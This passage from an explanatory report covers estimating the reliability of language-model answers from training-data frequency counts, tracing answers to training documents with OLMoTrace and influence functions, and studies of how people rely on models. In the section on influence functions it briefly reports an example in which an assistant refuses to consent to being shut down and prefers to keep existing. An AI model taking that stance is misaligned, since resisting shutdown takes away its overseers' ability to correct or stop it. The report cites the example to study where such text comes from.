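Counting errors change the reliability estimate most in the middle of the curve, where it is steepest. If a program misses 90% of the mentions of a subject that appears 100,000 times, the estimate falls from 73% to 55%. A count of zero needs separate treatment because zero has no logarithm. The developer could add one to every count, but it would be safer to measure accuracy separately for zero counts, since many of them come from failures to match a name.

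The developer then has to check the curve on new questions. Of the answers that get an estimate of about 73%, about 73% should be right.

### Calibrated labels that don't separate answers

Suppose Lyme disease has a count of 100,000, and the model correctly answers 73 of the 100 questions users ask about it. The display shows 73% next to every answer. These labels are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help users find the 27 wrong answers. Because every label is the same, the AUROC within the topic is 0.5, no better than guessing.

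The label separates right answers from wrong ones better across topics. Suppose users ask 100 questions at each of the four counts in the table, and the model is right as often as the curve predicts. The chance that a random right answer has a higher label than a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is then 0.86. With the same model and curve, that chance falls to 0.69 if users ask only about subjects with counts of 1,000 and 100,000. A test that mixes world-famous subjects with very obscure ones can therefore make a display look more useful than it would be to a doctor who asks only about fairly common diseases.

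Such a label could help someone decide whether to ask a model about a topic or open a textbook instead. Showing which of several answers about Lyme disease needs checking requires a signal that varies between answers.

### From one kind of question to another

A curve fitted to one set of questions can also be wrong for another. Suppose half of the test questions ask which country something is in, and half ask who directed a film. At a count of 100,000, the model gets 90% of the country questions right and 56% of the film questions. The curve gives 73% for both, which is correct for the mixture but 17 percentage points too high for someone who only asks about films.

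Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted a similar curve to academic references. They asked 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters to list ten works on each of 24 topics. They gave each reference a score from 0 to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. They had no access to the training data, so they used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly publications. Their curve also includes the size of the model:

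average score = σ(−5.19 + 1.48 · log₁₀ parameters in billions + 0.46 · log₁₀ works on the topic).

The largest topic was climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and the smallest was preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. For these two topics, the formula gives the following scores:

| Model size | 32 works | 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.04 | 0.26 |
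| 70 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.81 |

A developer who fitted the curve to the smallest of these models and reused it for the largest would badly underestimate the largest model's reliability. Smith and colleagues found that even models of the same size could differ by up to 0.23 because of how developers had trained them.

The curve explained 60% of the variation in scores, with model size accounting for 42 percentage points and the topic count for the other 18. Each score was an average over about ten references, so the curve would predict a single reference less well. One of the researchers co-founded the service that checked the references, but human reviewers agreed with 94% of its ratings, and it never passed a reference that they considered fabricated.

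Smith and colleagues caution that their constants are not universal, since they did not test other kinds of fact, such as numerical quantities or common sense. The correlation between topic count and score was also much weaker in the best model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at only 0.02, because it did well on nearly every topic. Yet it scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, the rarest topic, where a warning could still have helped.

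*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) examined individual papers instead of topics, using 100 references. The logarithm of a paper's citation count explained 56% of the variation in how accurately a model reproduced the paper's details. The fit was less precise for papers with few citations, where a user would most want a warning. The fit also excluded references that scored zero, so it shows only how accuracy varied among references that were at least partly right.

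### Counts compared with the model's own confidence

A developer already has another signal for each answer, which comes from the probability the model gives to each token it generates. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives the answer's average log-probability, which is higher when the model is more confident. An index for counting frequency is worth building only if the count adds information that the log-probability doesn't provide.

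Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving two RedPajama models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, questions from three tests: TriviaQA, NQ-Open (based on questions people typed into Google) and CoQA, where the model reads a passage and usually copies a few words from it. They then searched the models' 1.3-trillion-token training corpus for runs of one to five tokens from each question, for key phrases, and for the wording of each answer.

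Counts from the question predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. They did not measurably predict correctness on CoQA, presumably because the answer was in the passage. The log-probability of the answer was the best single predictor on all three tests.

Longer runs of tokens identify a subject more precisely, but many never appear in the corpus. In NQ-Open, 21% of four-token runs and 44% of five-token runs were absent, including ordinary wording such as "asked king to send him". A count of zero for such a run shows only that the corpus lacks that exact phrasing.

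On TriviaQA, the average count-based score differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.00003). But the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, so a display could not use the score to reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results for the larger model, with log-probability alone and with counts added:

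| | Simple log-probability cut-off | Decision tree, without → with counts | Neural network, without → with counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TriviaQA** | 76.2% | 77.3% → 78.1% | 77.6% → 78.1% |
| **NQ-Open** | 64.2% | 58.8% → 72.7% | 54.6% → 58.8% |
| **CoQA** | 69.7% | 71.2% → 72.8% | 70.7% → 70.4% |

On TriviaQA, the neural network gained half a percentage point, while results varied by about two points from run to run. Even this small gain may not come from the counts, because the researchers added the log-probability of the question at the same time.

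The gains on NQ-Open look much larger, but the results varied by 6 to 11 points from run to run, and the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 33 questions. The classifiers without counts were a poor baseline, because a simple cut-off on the same log-probability did better than either. The decision tree with counts beat that cut-off by 8.5 points, but the neural network with counts did worse than the cut-off.

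Part of the benefit on NQ-Open came from detecting broken output. In many cases the model had printed only the marker that introduces a question, sometimes with fairly high confidence. The counts helped a decision tree isolate 57 such failures. This is useful for cleaning up results, but users don't need a frequency display to see that the marker doesn't answer their question.

The RedPajama models date from 2023 and are very small by current standards, so these results may not hold for a modern chatbot. Counts might add less for a model that answers most questions correctly, whether the facts are common or rare, but they might also add more, because post-training can make a model's probabilities a less reliable guide to whether its answers are correct.

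### Counting the question and answer together

Counts look more useful when they include the model's answer. In *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia documents in their collection that mention both the entity in the question and the one in the model's answer.

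They used half of the questions to train a small classifier and the other half to see how often it correctly predicted whether an answer was right. These are averages over the three models and three kinds of question:

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The model states whether it is certain | 53.9% |
| Popularity of the entity in the question | 68.7% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 76.0% |
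| Probability of the answer | 78.4% |
| Documents mentioning both entities | 79.9% |
| Probability and the model's own popularity ratings | 80.3% |
| Probability and all the Wikipedia measures | 83.7% |

Adding the Wikipedia measures to the model's probability improved predictions by 5.24 percentage points. The model can instead rate its own familiarity with the entities and their relationship from 1 to 10. This requires no corpus, but the gain was only 1.85 points, just over a third as large.

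The gain also varied widely between models. It was 7.6 points for Llama, 6.5 for Qwen and 1.6 for GPT-3.5, which was the most accurate of the three. GPT-3.5 got about 95% of the film questions right, so it had little room to improve on those. All three models are old now, and the trend suggests that a frequency signal may add less to stronger models.

The popularity of the question's entity, the closest of these measures to a topic label, was a weak signal on its own. In seven of the nine combinations of model and question type, it correlated more strongly with the model's confidence than with its accuracy. Ni and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a question can make a model confident even when it doesn't know the answer. A label showing that a topic is common might then encourage users to trust answers the model is already too confident about.

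Counting the pair works better because the models' wrong answers tended to be more famous than the right ones but to appear with the question's entity less often. For example, Llama named Coline Serreau as the director of *Itinéraire d'un enfant gâté*, which Claude Lelouch directed. It gave the answer an average probability of 0.95, above the 0.85 cut-off for predicting that it was right. But only one document mentioned both Serreau and the film, compared with an average of 15 for such pairs, and the combined classifier rejected the answer.

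The same signal can lead the classifier to reject a right answer. Llama correctly named Rob Epstein as the director of *The Celluloid Closet* with a probability of 0.99. No document in the collection mentioned both Epstein and the film, so the classifier changed its prediction for the answer from "right" to "wrong".

The classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of question each time, so the study does not show whether one trained on questions about films would work on questions about songs. Many questions people ask a chatbot also contain no pair of entities to count.

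### Using counts to decide when to search

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, used counts to decide when a model should look something up. Their system works in two stages:

1. Before the model answers, the system counts each entity in the question. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia and gives the results to the model.
2. After each sentence, a small language model extracts the factual claims. If the two entities in a claim never appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the corpus, the system searches again and the model rewrites the sentence.

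In one example, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. After a first search, it correctly named the director, Xawery Żuławski, but invented a mother called Anna Żuławski. The two names never appeared together in the corpus, so the system searched for his mother and found Małgorzata Braunek.

With OLMo 2 models and the 4-trillion-token corpus they were trained on, the system beat the best alternative by 5 to 12 percentage points on two tests of questions that require several facts. Most of the alternatives used signals from inside the model, such as token probabilities. Counts from the OLMo 2 corpus also helped with models whose training data is secret. On one of the tests, GPT-5-chat scored 59.7% with the system and 51.0% with the best alternative.

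Min and colleagues compared whole systems, which also differed in how often they searched and what they searched for, so their results do not show how well a count alone predicts that an answer is right. The results therefore do not necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found the model's log-probability more useful than counts. The rule also relies heavily on the pair check. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, removing that check lowered the score on one test from 32.7% to 27.6%, while removing the check on individual entities lowered it to 30.2%. Raising the threshold for individual entities from 1,000 to 10 million hardly changed the score.

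There is some evidence that counts help most where the model's own signals fail. For questions whose entities appeared at most ten times, two methods based on internal signals did almost no better than using no search. Min and colleagues' system improved the score on these questions by 10 to 17 points. For entities that appeared up to 1,000 times, the internal signals were competitive.

False alarms also do less harm in a search trigger than in a warning. If the count misses a pair because the corpus uses a different name, the system runs an unnecessary search, which takes a little time. A warning based on the same mistake could lead a user to reject a right answer. A count above zero doesn't guarantee a right answer either, as with Dante and Ravenna.

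### Jadair's test with sports leagues

In 2026, Jadair looked for a method that ordinary users could apply without access to a corpus or a model's probabilities. Jadair chose eight sports leagues, from the American National Football League to the Finnish women's basketball league, and used the number of Google results for each as a proxy for the amount of training text. The main question was how many hours of playing time each league had in total in the season ending in 2023, including playoffs but not overtime. To answer, a model had to find the number of games and combine it with the length of a game.

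Jadair asked four models (Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast) this question with web search on. Each model did two runs per league, with five separate conversations in each run, which made 320 answers in total. The models' stated confidence had almost no relationship with their accuracy (R² = 0.02, where R² is the share of variation that a fitted line explains).

Search counts did better. Gemini was accurate on leagues with more than about 50 million results, and its three lowest scores were for the three leagues with the fewest. But Jadair thought that the cut-off would probably differ for other topics and models, and eventually dropped search counts in favour of a procedure with two steps:

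1. Turn web search off and ask a simple question on the same topic whose answer is easy to check, such as the winning score in the league's final. If the model refuses to answer, don't rely on it for this topic.
2. Turn web search on and ask the real question several times in separate conversations. The more the answers differ, the less one should trust them.

The simple question tests whether the model has learned anything about the league, whereas a search count only suggests how much there was to learn. Surprisingly, in this experiment it didn't matter whether the model answered the simple question correctly, as long as it answered. After Jadair removed the cases where a model refused, the agreement between repeated answers explained 99.5% of the variation in average accuracy.

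This figure is less impressive than it seems, partly because Jadair calculated accuracy and agreement from the same five answers. Suppose the true playing time is 100 hours. If a model answers 100 four times and 70 once, the odd answer lowers both its average accuracy and its agreement. If it answers 70 every time, its agreement is perfect but its accuracy is only 70%. The near-perfect relationship therefore mainly shows that consistent mistakes were rare among the remaining cases. The full data did include such mistakes. For example, ChatGPT-5-mini repeatedly overestimated the number of games in the Finnish league, though the first step would have warned the user because the model had refused the simple question.

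Jadair used half of the data to develop the procedure and the other half to test it, but both halves had the same leagues and questions. The answers were all numbers, and 93% of them were within 10% of the truth, so a few mistakes strongly affected the results. Jadair describes the work as exploratory, and it has not been peer reviewed. Ni and colleagues' results give it some support. In their work, agreement between repeated answers correctly predicted whether an answer was right in 76% of cases, which is useful but far from the near-certainty that Jadair's figure suggests.

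### Why multiplying the scores doesn't work

Jadair's original proposal combined three signals by multiplying them. For the question about whether a person's symptoms mean Lyme disease, the confidences were 95% for the amount of training text, 25% for coverage of the specific symptoms and 50% for the stability of the answer:

95% × 25% × 50% ≈ 12%.

But each of the three numbers is already meant to be a probability that the answer is right, so they shouldn't be multiplied together. If three weather forecasters each give a 95% chance of rain, it would be wrong to multiply their forecasts and report an 86% chance. Because every signal in Jadair's formula is capped at 95%, the highest score it can give is also 86%. A model that is right 99% of the time on well-covered questions would always look less reliable than it is.

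The three signals overlap, so multiplying them can lower the score three times for a single problem. If the training data contains little about a topic, it is also less likely to contain text close to the specific question, and the model's answers are more likely to vary. Multiplication would make sense if the numbers were the chances of three independent conditions, and the answer was right only when all three held. Jadair acknowledges that the signals are related and that a more rigorous formula should account for this.

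Even if the evidence were independent, the correct calculation would be different. Suppose half of the model's answers are right, and the three signals are independent among both right and wrong answers. We can then multiply the odds, which are 19 to 1 for a probability of 95%, 1 to 3 for 25%, and 1 to 1 for 50%. The product is 19 × 1/3 × 1, or about 6.3 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. If three-quarters of the model's answers are right, the same evidence gives 41%, because a signal of 50% is then worse than average. Neither figure is a real estimate for the Lyme disease question, but they show that 12% does not follow from the three confidences.

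The product could still serve as a rough ranking. It puts the Lyme disease question well below Jadair's other example, the minimum wire gauge for a 20-amp circuit, which scores 86%. To get a probability, a developer can extend the curve from the start of this section and fit all the signals together:

P(correct) = σ(a + b₁ · log₁₀ count + b₂ · log-probability + b₃ · agreement between answers).

Fitting the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ on questions with known answers can account for overlap among the three signals. If the count adds no information beyond the other two, b₁ will be close to zero, and the developer can leave the count out.

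## Tracing an answer to particular training documents

A count doesn't show the user any of the training documents, even after a developer has turned it into a good estimate of reliability. Suppose a model answers that doctors usually treat early Lyme disease with doxycycline, and a display shows that 100,000 training documents discuss the disease. Someone checking the answer would learn more from seeing which of those documents shaped it, and whether they came from hospitals or from shops selling herbal cures.

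Training data attribution means estimating which documents contributed to a particular output. One approach, which takes little computation, is to look for documents that share wording with the answer. Another, which takes much more computation, is to estimate how the answer would have changed if a document had carried more or less weight in training. The two approaches often pick out different documents.

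### Matching the answer's wording

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), highlights parts of an answer that occur word for word in the model's training data and shows documents that contain them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches everything that Ai2 used to train OLMo 2 32B Instruct, including the post-training data. This comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool runs after the model has finished its answer, in five steps:

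1. Find the longest runs of tokens in the answer that also occur in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. Keep the most unusual runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten extracts that contain each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge extracts from the same document.
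5. Rank the documents by their relevance to the question and answer, and use stronger colours for the more relevant ones.

Trying every possible run in the first step would take too long, so OLMoTrace uses the alphabetical list of suffixes in an infini-gram index. If the corpus is the seven-word example from earlier, "the duke met the duke of york", and the model answers "the duke of kent", the corpus doesn't contain the whole answer, but the answer would fall between the suffixes "the duke met the duke of york" and "the duke of york". One of these two neighbours must share the longest opening with the answer, so the tool only has to check both to find "the duke of". It repeats this for each later position in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

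In the second step, the tool multiplies together each token's share of the training data for every run, and keeps the runs with the smallest products first. Four tokens that each make up one in 1,000 tokens of the data give 10⁻¹², while three that each make up one in 100,000 give 10⁻¹⁵. The tool would therefore keep the three-token run first, although it is shorter. Liu and colleagues had tried keeping the longest runs, but these led to less relevant documents.

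The last step ranks documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains and gives more weight to rare words.

Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which need the most computation, on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use of its models. The answers averaged 458 tokens, and the steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine without a GPU.

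They also had a human expert score the relevance of the top five documents for each conversation from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a page about brain cancer symptoms would score 0, one about cancer in general 1, one about the side effects of breast cancer treatment 2, and one about a symptom of breast cancer 3. For an early version of the tool, the expert's scores averaged 1.90 for the top document and 1.43 for the top five. For the final version, the averages were 1.82 and 1.50, but these scores came from GPT-4o, whose scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the expert's. GPT-4o gave 63% of the top documents at least a 2. The scale only measures whether a document is on the right subject, so a page that lists false symptoms could still score 3.

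Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the model's wording, and that users shouldn't treat a match as supporting evidence or a citation. In one of their examples, OLMo correctly solved a math competition problem, and one line of its working, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, also appears in the post-training data. The model may have reproduced that line, or it may have learned the method from many other examples.

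A match can also be misleading as evidence, because the matching document may reject the claim. For example, the words "vaccines cause autism" occur in the sentence "There is no evidence that vaccines cause autism". OLMoTrace shows 80 tokens of text around each match and lets the user open a longer extract, often with the address of the original page. To check a claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, for instance, the user can open a matching page, read what it says and judge the source.

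Ai2 launched the tool in April 2025 for its flagship models, including OLMo 2 32B Instruct (Liu 2025, *Going beyond open data*). It extended the tool to OLMo 3 that November, according to an Ai2 announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. A company with a closed model could build the same tool for its own users, but outsiders could not.

### When the wording changes

Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data" on its *Olmo 3* page, but exact matching cannot trace text that a model has reworded. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested this with code, where programmers often keep a program's structure but rename its variables. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 snippets, replaced some of the repeated names with random strings, and checked how highly OLMoTrace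 and their own tool, HybridSourceTracker, ranked the original snippet.

HybridSourceTracker first uses embeddings to find the 100 snippets closest to the fragment. It then compares short runs of characters. Renaming a variable changes only the runs that include its name. In the table, a tool scores 100% if it always ranks the right source first and 50% if it always ranks it second.

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
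|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

OLMoTrace does better on very short fragments because they seldom contain a changed name. In longer fragments, each changed name breaks a match into pieces, and many unrelated files contain the same short pieces. Changed names make exact matching much less effective, but OLMoTrace still found many of the sources.

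The gap is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The scores for HybridSourceTracker come from a test in which the researchers applied the renaming procedure only about half the time. Gurioli and colleagues call their experiments with OLMoTrace preliminary, and the experiments used altered human-written code instead of model-written code.

Exact matching can also miss the sources of ordinary prose. A model that learned about doxycycline from hundreds of differently worded pages may write a sentence that shares only a few consecutive words with any of them. Exact matching works best when a model recites a text, but the Hubble experiments showed that varied wording can make facts easier for a model to use.

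### What an influence function estimates

The most direct way to find out whether a document shaped an answer is to train the model again without that document. Doing this for every document would require billions of training runs. An influence function estimates the effect of removing a document from a single trained model by calculating how an output would change if that document had slightly more weight in training.

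Let θ stand for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for its loss on document z, which is lower when the model predicts the document better. Let f(θ) be a score for the answer, such as its log-probability. The influence of z on the answer is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ).

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of how much a quantity would change if each weight increased slightly. H is the Hessian, a grid of numbers describing how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Multiplying −H⁻¹ by the document's gradient estimates how the weights would move if the document counted for more. To convert this movement into a change in the answer's score, we multiply it by the answer's gradient. The raised T means that we multiply matching entries and add up the results. If there are N documents, adding another copy of z changes the score by about influence/N.

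Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and three training documents, and the loss on each document is ½(θ − x)², where x is 1, 2 and 6. The average loss is lowest when θ is the average of the three numbers, which is 3. Let f(θ) = θ, so its gradient is 1. H is also 1, and the gradient for the third document is 3 − 6 = −3. Its influence is therefore −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3, and adding a second copy should raise θ by 3/3 = 1, to 4. The true new average of 1, 2, 6 and 6 is 3.75. The estimate is a little too high because the formula is a linear approximation, and adding one document to three is a big change. With 1,000 copies of each document, the estimate for adding one more would be almost exact.

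### Approximations for large models

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, making it far too large to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and breaks each layer's grid into much smaller ones. This made it possible to study models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for the largest models in earlier work.

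The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop before then, and many different weights may fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore added a constant that keeps the calculation stable. They explain that the formula now estimates what would happen if the model adjusted to a document while its weights and outputs stayed close to their current values, instead of what would happen after full retraining.

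They also searched only part of the pretraining data, used only some of the weights in each layer, and left out the effects of post-training.

The study found that influence was spread over many texts, and that the most influential ones changed with model size. In one example, an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and writes that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts included a news article about whether an Israeli government had the "right to continue existing", which shares the wording but not the subject. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included two texts that a search for matching words would probably miss: a scene from a novel about a spaceship's computer, Hal, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

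Grosse and colleagues also found that a text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. This fits the later finding by Calderon and colleagues that models do worse on questions that reverse the order in the source text.

### Texts that state a fact and texts that change the answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4 and searched all 365 million passages of that corpus. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers. It also scales every gradient to the same length, because long, irrelevant passages would otherwise often rank highest.

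Researchers compared TrackStar with BM25 on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. For each fact, they used another language model to check whether any of the top ten passages stated it. They also trained the model being studied for one extra step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten** | 84.5% | 51.5% |
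| **Average rise in the right answer's probability** | 0.83% | 2.11% |

Plain word search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar chose had over 2.5 times as much effect on the model. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than those TrackStar chose.

Some of the influential passages would puzzle a user. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about a political scientist called Alemayehu Mariam. The passage doesn't mention Shumye's death, but it may have helped the model associate the first name with Ethiopia. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top-ranked passage was about a gaming podcast, and its ranking seems to be an error.

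These results varied with frequency. When between 100 and 1,000 passages mentioned both halves of a fact, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated it. For rarer facts, more of the top passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing from similar names. The share stating the fact also fell when more than 10,000 passages mentioned both halves. Some of those facts were badly worded. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the model learns very common facts early, so passages about them have only small gradients by the end of training.

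This could also help explain why supporting passages had so little effect in the one-step test. Training a finished model on a passage is different from training a model without it, and a model that has already learned a fact gains little from more training on it.

### Whether attributions survive retraining

To test an attribution properly, researchers need to remove the attributed documents from the training data and retrain the model. They should also compare the result with a model trained after removing the same number of random documents, because losing any training data can make a model worse. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) makes this comparison for GPT-2.

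In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) took facts that small models had learned, removed sentences related to each fact from the training data, and retrained the models from scratch on the remaining text. For the capital of Poland, for example, they removed every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, along with sentences that mentioned only one of the two if its name was fairly rare. If the retrained model no longer knew the fact, the removed sentences had probably taught it to the original model, and a good attribution method should find them.

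At best, only 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. With one method, 66% of that model's top sentences mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. The same methods did much better on some grammar rules, where up to 86% of the top sentences contained the relevant construction.

Ruis and colleagues, whom Sindlinger and colleagues cite, found similar problems in larger models. In models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, the 500 most influential documents included one that supported the fact in only 30–55% of cases.

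It was also hard to make the small models forget facts. Removing the relevant sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on well-covered facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. A model may guess an answer from related facts or from how common a name is, and then there may be no particular document to find. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may also have affected the results.

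Other tests have been more encouraging. *DATE-LM* (2025) used training data containing false facts, made by changes such as replacing Italy with Canada, then removed the ten examples each method ranked highest for each entity. After retraining, the model repeated the false facts less often when attribution methods had ranked the examples than when simpler search methods had. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing data or changing its weight.

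Technical choices may explain some of the disagreement. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, noticed that the usual calculation almost ignores words that a model already predicts well. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the next token in a training document. The usual loss is −log p, and its gradient is

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)].

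If the model has learned from a document that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, it may give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99. The factor 1 − p is then 0.01, so the word that states the fact gets very little weight. The researchers removed this factor by using the gradient on the right. They then deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model. With the attribution method TRAK, removing the factor increased the drop in accuracy on the facts from 8% to 40%. With EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% when they removed the factor and also scored each document only by its ten most influential tokens.

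### Why common facts are hard to trace

Yu and colleagues also tested how repetition affects attribution. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and varied how many differently worded documents they used to teach each fact. They measured what share of those documents each method ranked at the top.

TRAK found about 90% of the documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. After the researchers changed the gradient and scored each document only by its ten most influential tokens, several methods found nearly all the documents. But these results came from fine-tuning on simple, artificial facts, and the same methods still had difficulty with more complicated rules. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name.

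Even with a perfect estimate of each document's effect, a list of influential documents is most meaningful for facts with few sources. Suppose 10,000 documents state that Paris is the capital of France. Removing any one would change almost nothing, so each has almost no influence, although the model might not know the fact if all 10,000 were missing. Sindlinger and colleagues mention this weakness of estimating effects one document at a time.

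For common subjects, adding up influence over groups of documents may be more useful. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that does this to find out where a model's social reasoning comes from. Sindlinger and colleagues' results give this approach some support, because their estimates were higher on average for sentences that contained the relevant fact or construction than for other sentences, even though the top ten for a particular question were often wrong.

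### Showing documents and showing counts

Exact matching is fast enough for a chatbot, but influence functions are much harder to use at this scale. TrackStar's stored gradients for C4, which has 160 billion tokens, take up 87 TB. OLMo 3's corpus is about 46 times larger, so the same method would need roughly 4,000 TB, compared with 50 TB for the infini-gram index. A developer would also have to recalculate the gradients for each new model.

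Either method lets a reader judge the documents, which is the main advantage of showing them. Someone who asks whether fluoride in drinking water causes cancer could see that a supporting page belongs to a company selling water filters, or that it dates from 1998, which a count of 5,000 documents wouldn't show. But the reader has to open the pages, and a list of sources might make an answer seem more trustworthy to people who don't.

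Matching documents can't show how well the training data covers a subject. Three matching pages could be the only ones in the corpus or three out of three million. OLMoTrace shows at most ten extracts for each run of words, so a sentence with ten matches looks the same as one with 100,000. If the model has paraphrased its sources, there may be no long matches, even for a subject with a huge amount of training text. A topic count is still available then, and the display can show it before the model writes anything.

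A display could easily show the total number of exact matches next to the extracts, because the search that finds the extracts also gives the total. Users who saw "10 of 48,000 matches" would know that they were looking at a small sample. The total covers only one wording, so a sentence about Lyme disease might have only three matches while 100,000 documents discuss the disease. The display would need to label the number of matches separately from the number of documents on the topic.

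## What users do when told how familiar an input is to the model

No published experiment appears to have shown people how often a topic occurs in a language model's training data and then measured what they did with the model's answers. In the most similar experiments, researchers told people that a particular case was unlike a model's training data. Other experiments showed people a model's confidence, a general warning or a list of sources. All of this is indirect evidence of how people would respond to a frequency display, and many of the experiments used simple prediction programs instead of chatbots.

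### How people treat unfamiliar cases without a label

People may need a display of familiarity because they don't necessarily rely less on a model when its training data covered a case poorly. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied reliance under covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. People relied on the model more for unfamiliar inputs, where it performed worse, a result that Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call surprising in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. One possible reason is that unfamiliar cases are often harder for people too, and people tend to take more advice when a task is hard.

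*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reported mixed results. In two tasks, participants used records of real defendants to predict either whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial or whether they would reoffend within two years. In a third task, participants guessed a person's profession from a short online biography. To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers trained the prediction programs only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, or on biographies of at least 281 characters. They then tested the programs on younger defendants and shorter biographies as well.

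In each task, 1,296 participants judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases each, without labels showing which were which. The table shows how often people and programs were right when they worked alone.

| Task | People, familiar | Program, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Program, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
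| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

In both tasks about defendants, participants agreed with the program roughly 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. In the task about release before trial, they also agreed with fewer of its wrong predictions. But agreement fell even among participants who never saw the program's predictions, so at least part of the drop happened because people and the program judged young defendants differently, not because people noticed bad advice. For biographies, participants agreed with the program slightly more often on unfamiliar cases, perhaps because short texts made them less sure of their own judgment.

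Some participants could change details such as a defendant's age and watch the prediction change. They did not accept fewer wrong predictions than people who saw a fixed explanation, but in the tasks about defendants they were more likely to find the help useful. Asking users whether they like a frequency display would therefore be a poor test of whether it works.

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people who get little feedback on a model judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure. Chatbot users also have few chances to learn where a model is weak. A history teacher may feel sure about the French Revolution, which appears in a huge amount of training text. If the model agrees with the teacher there, the teacher may also trust it about an eighteenth-century village court, which probably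 appears in much less.

### Telling people that a case is unusual

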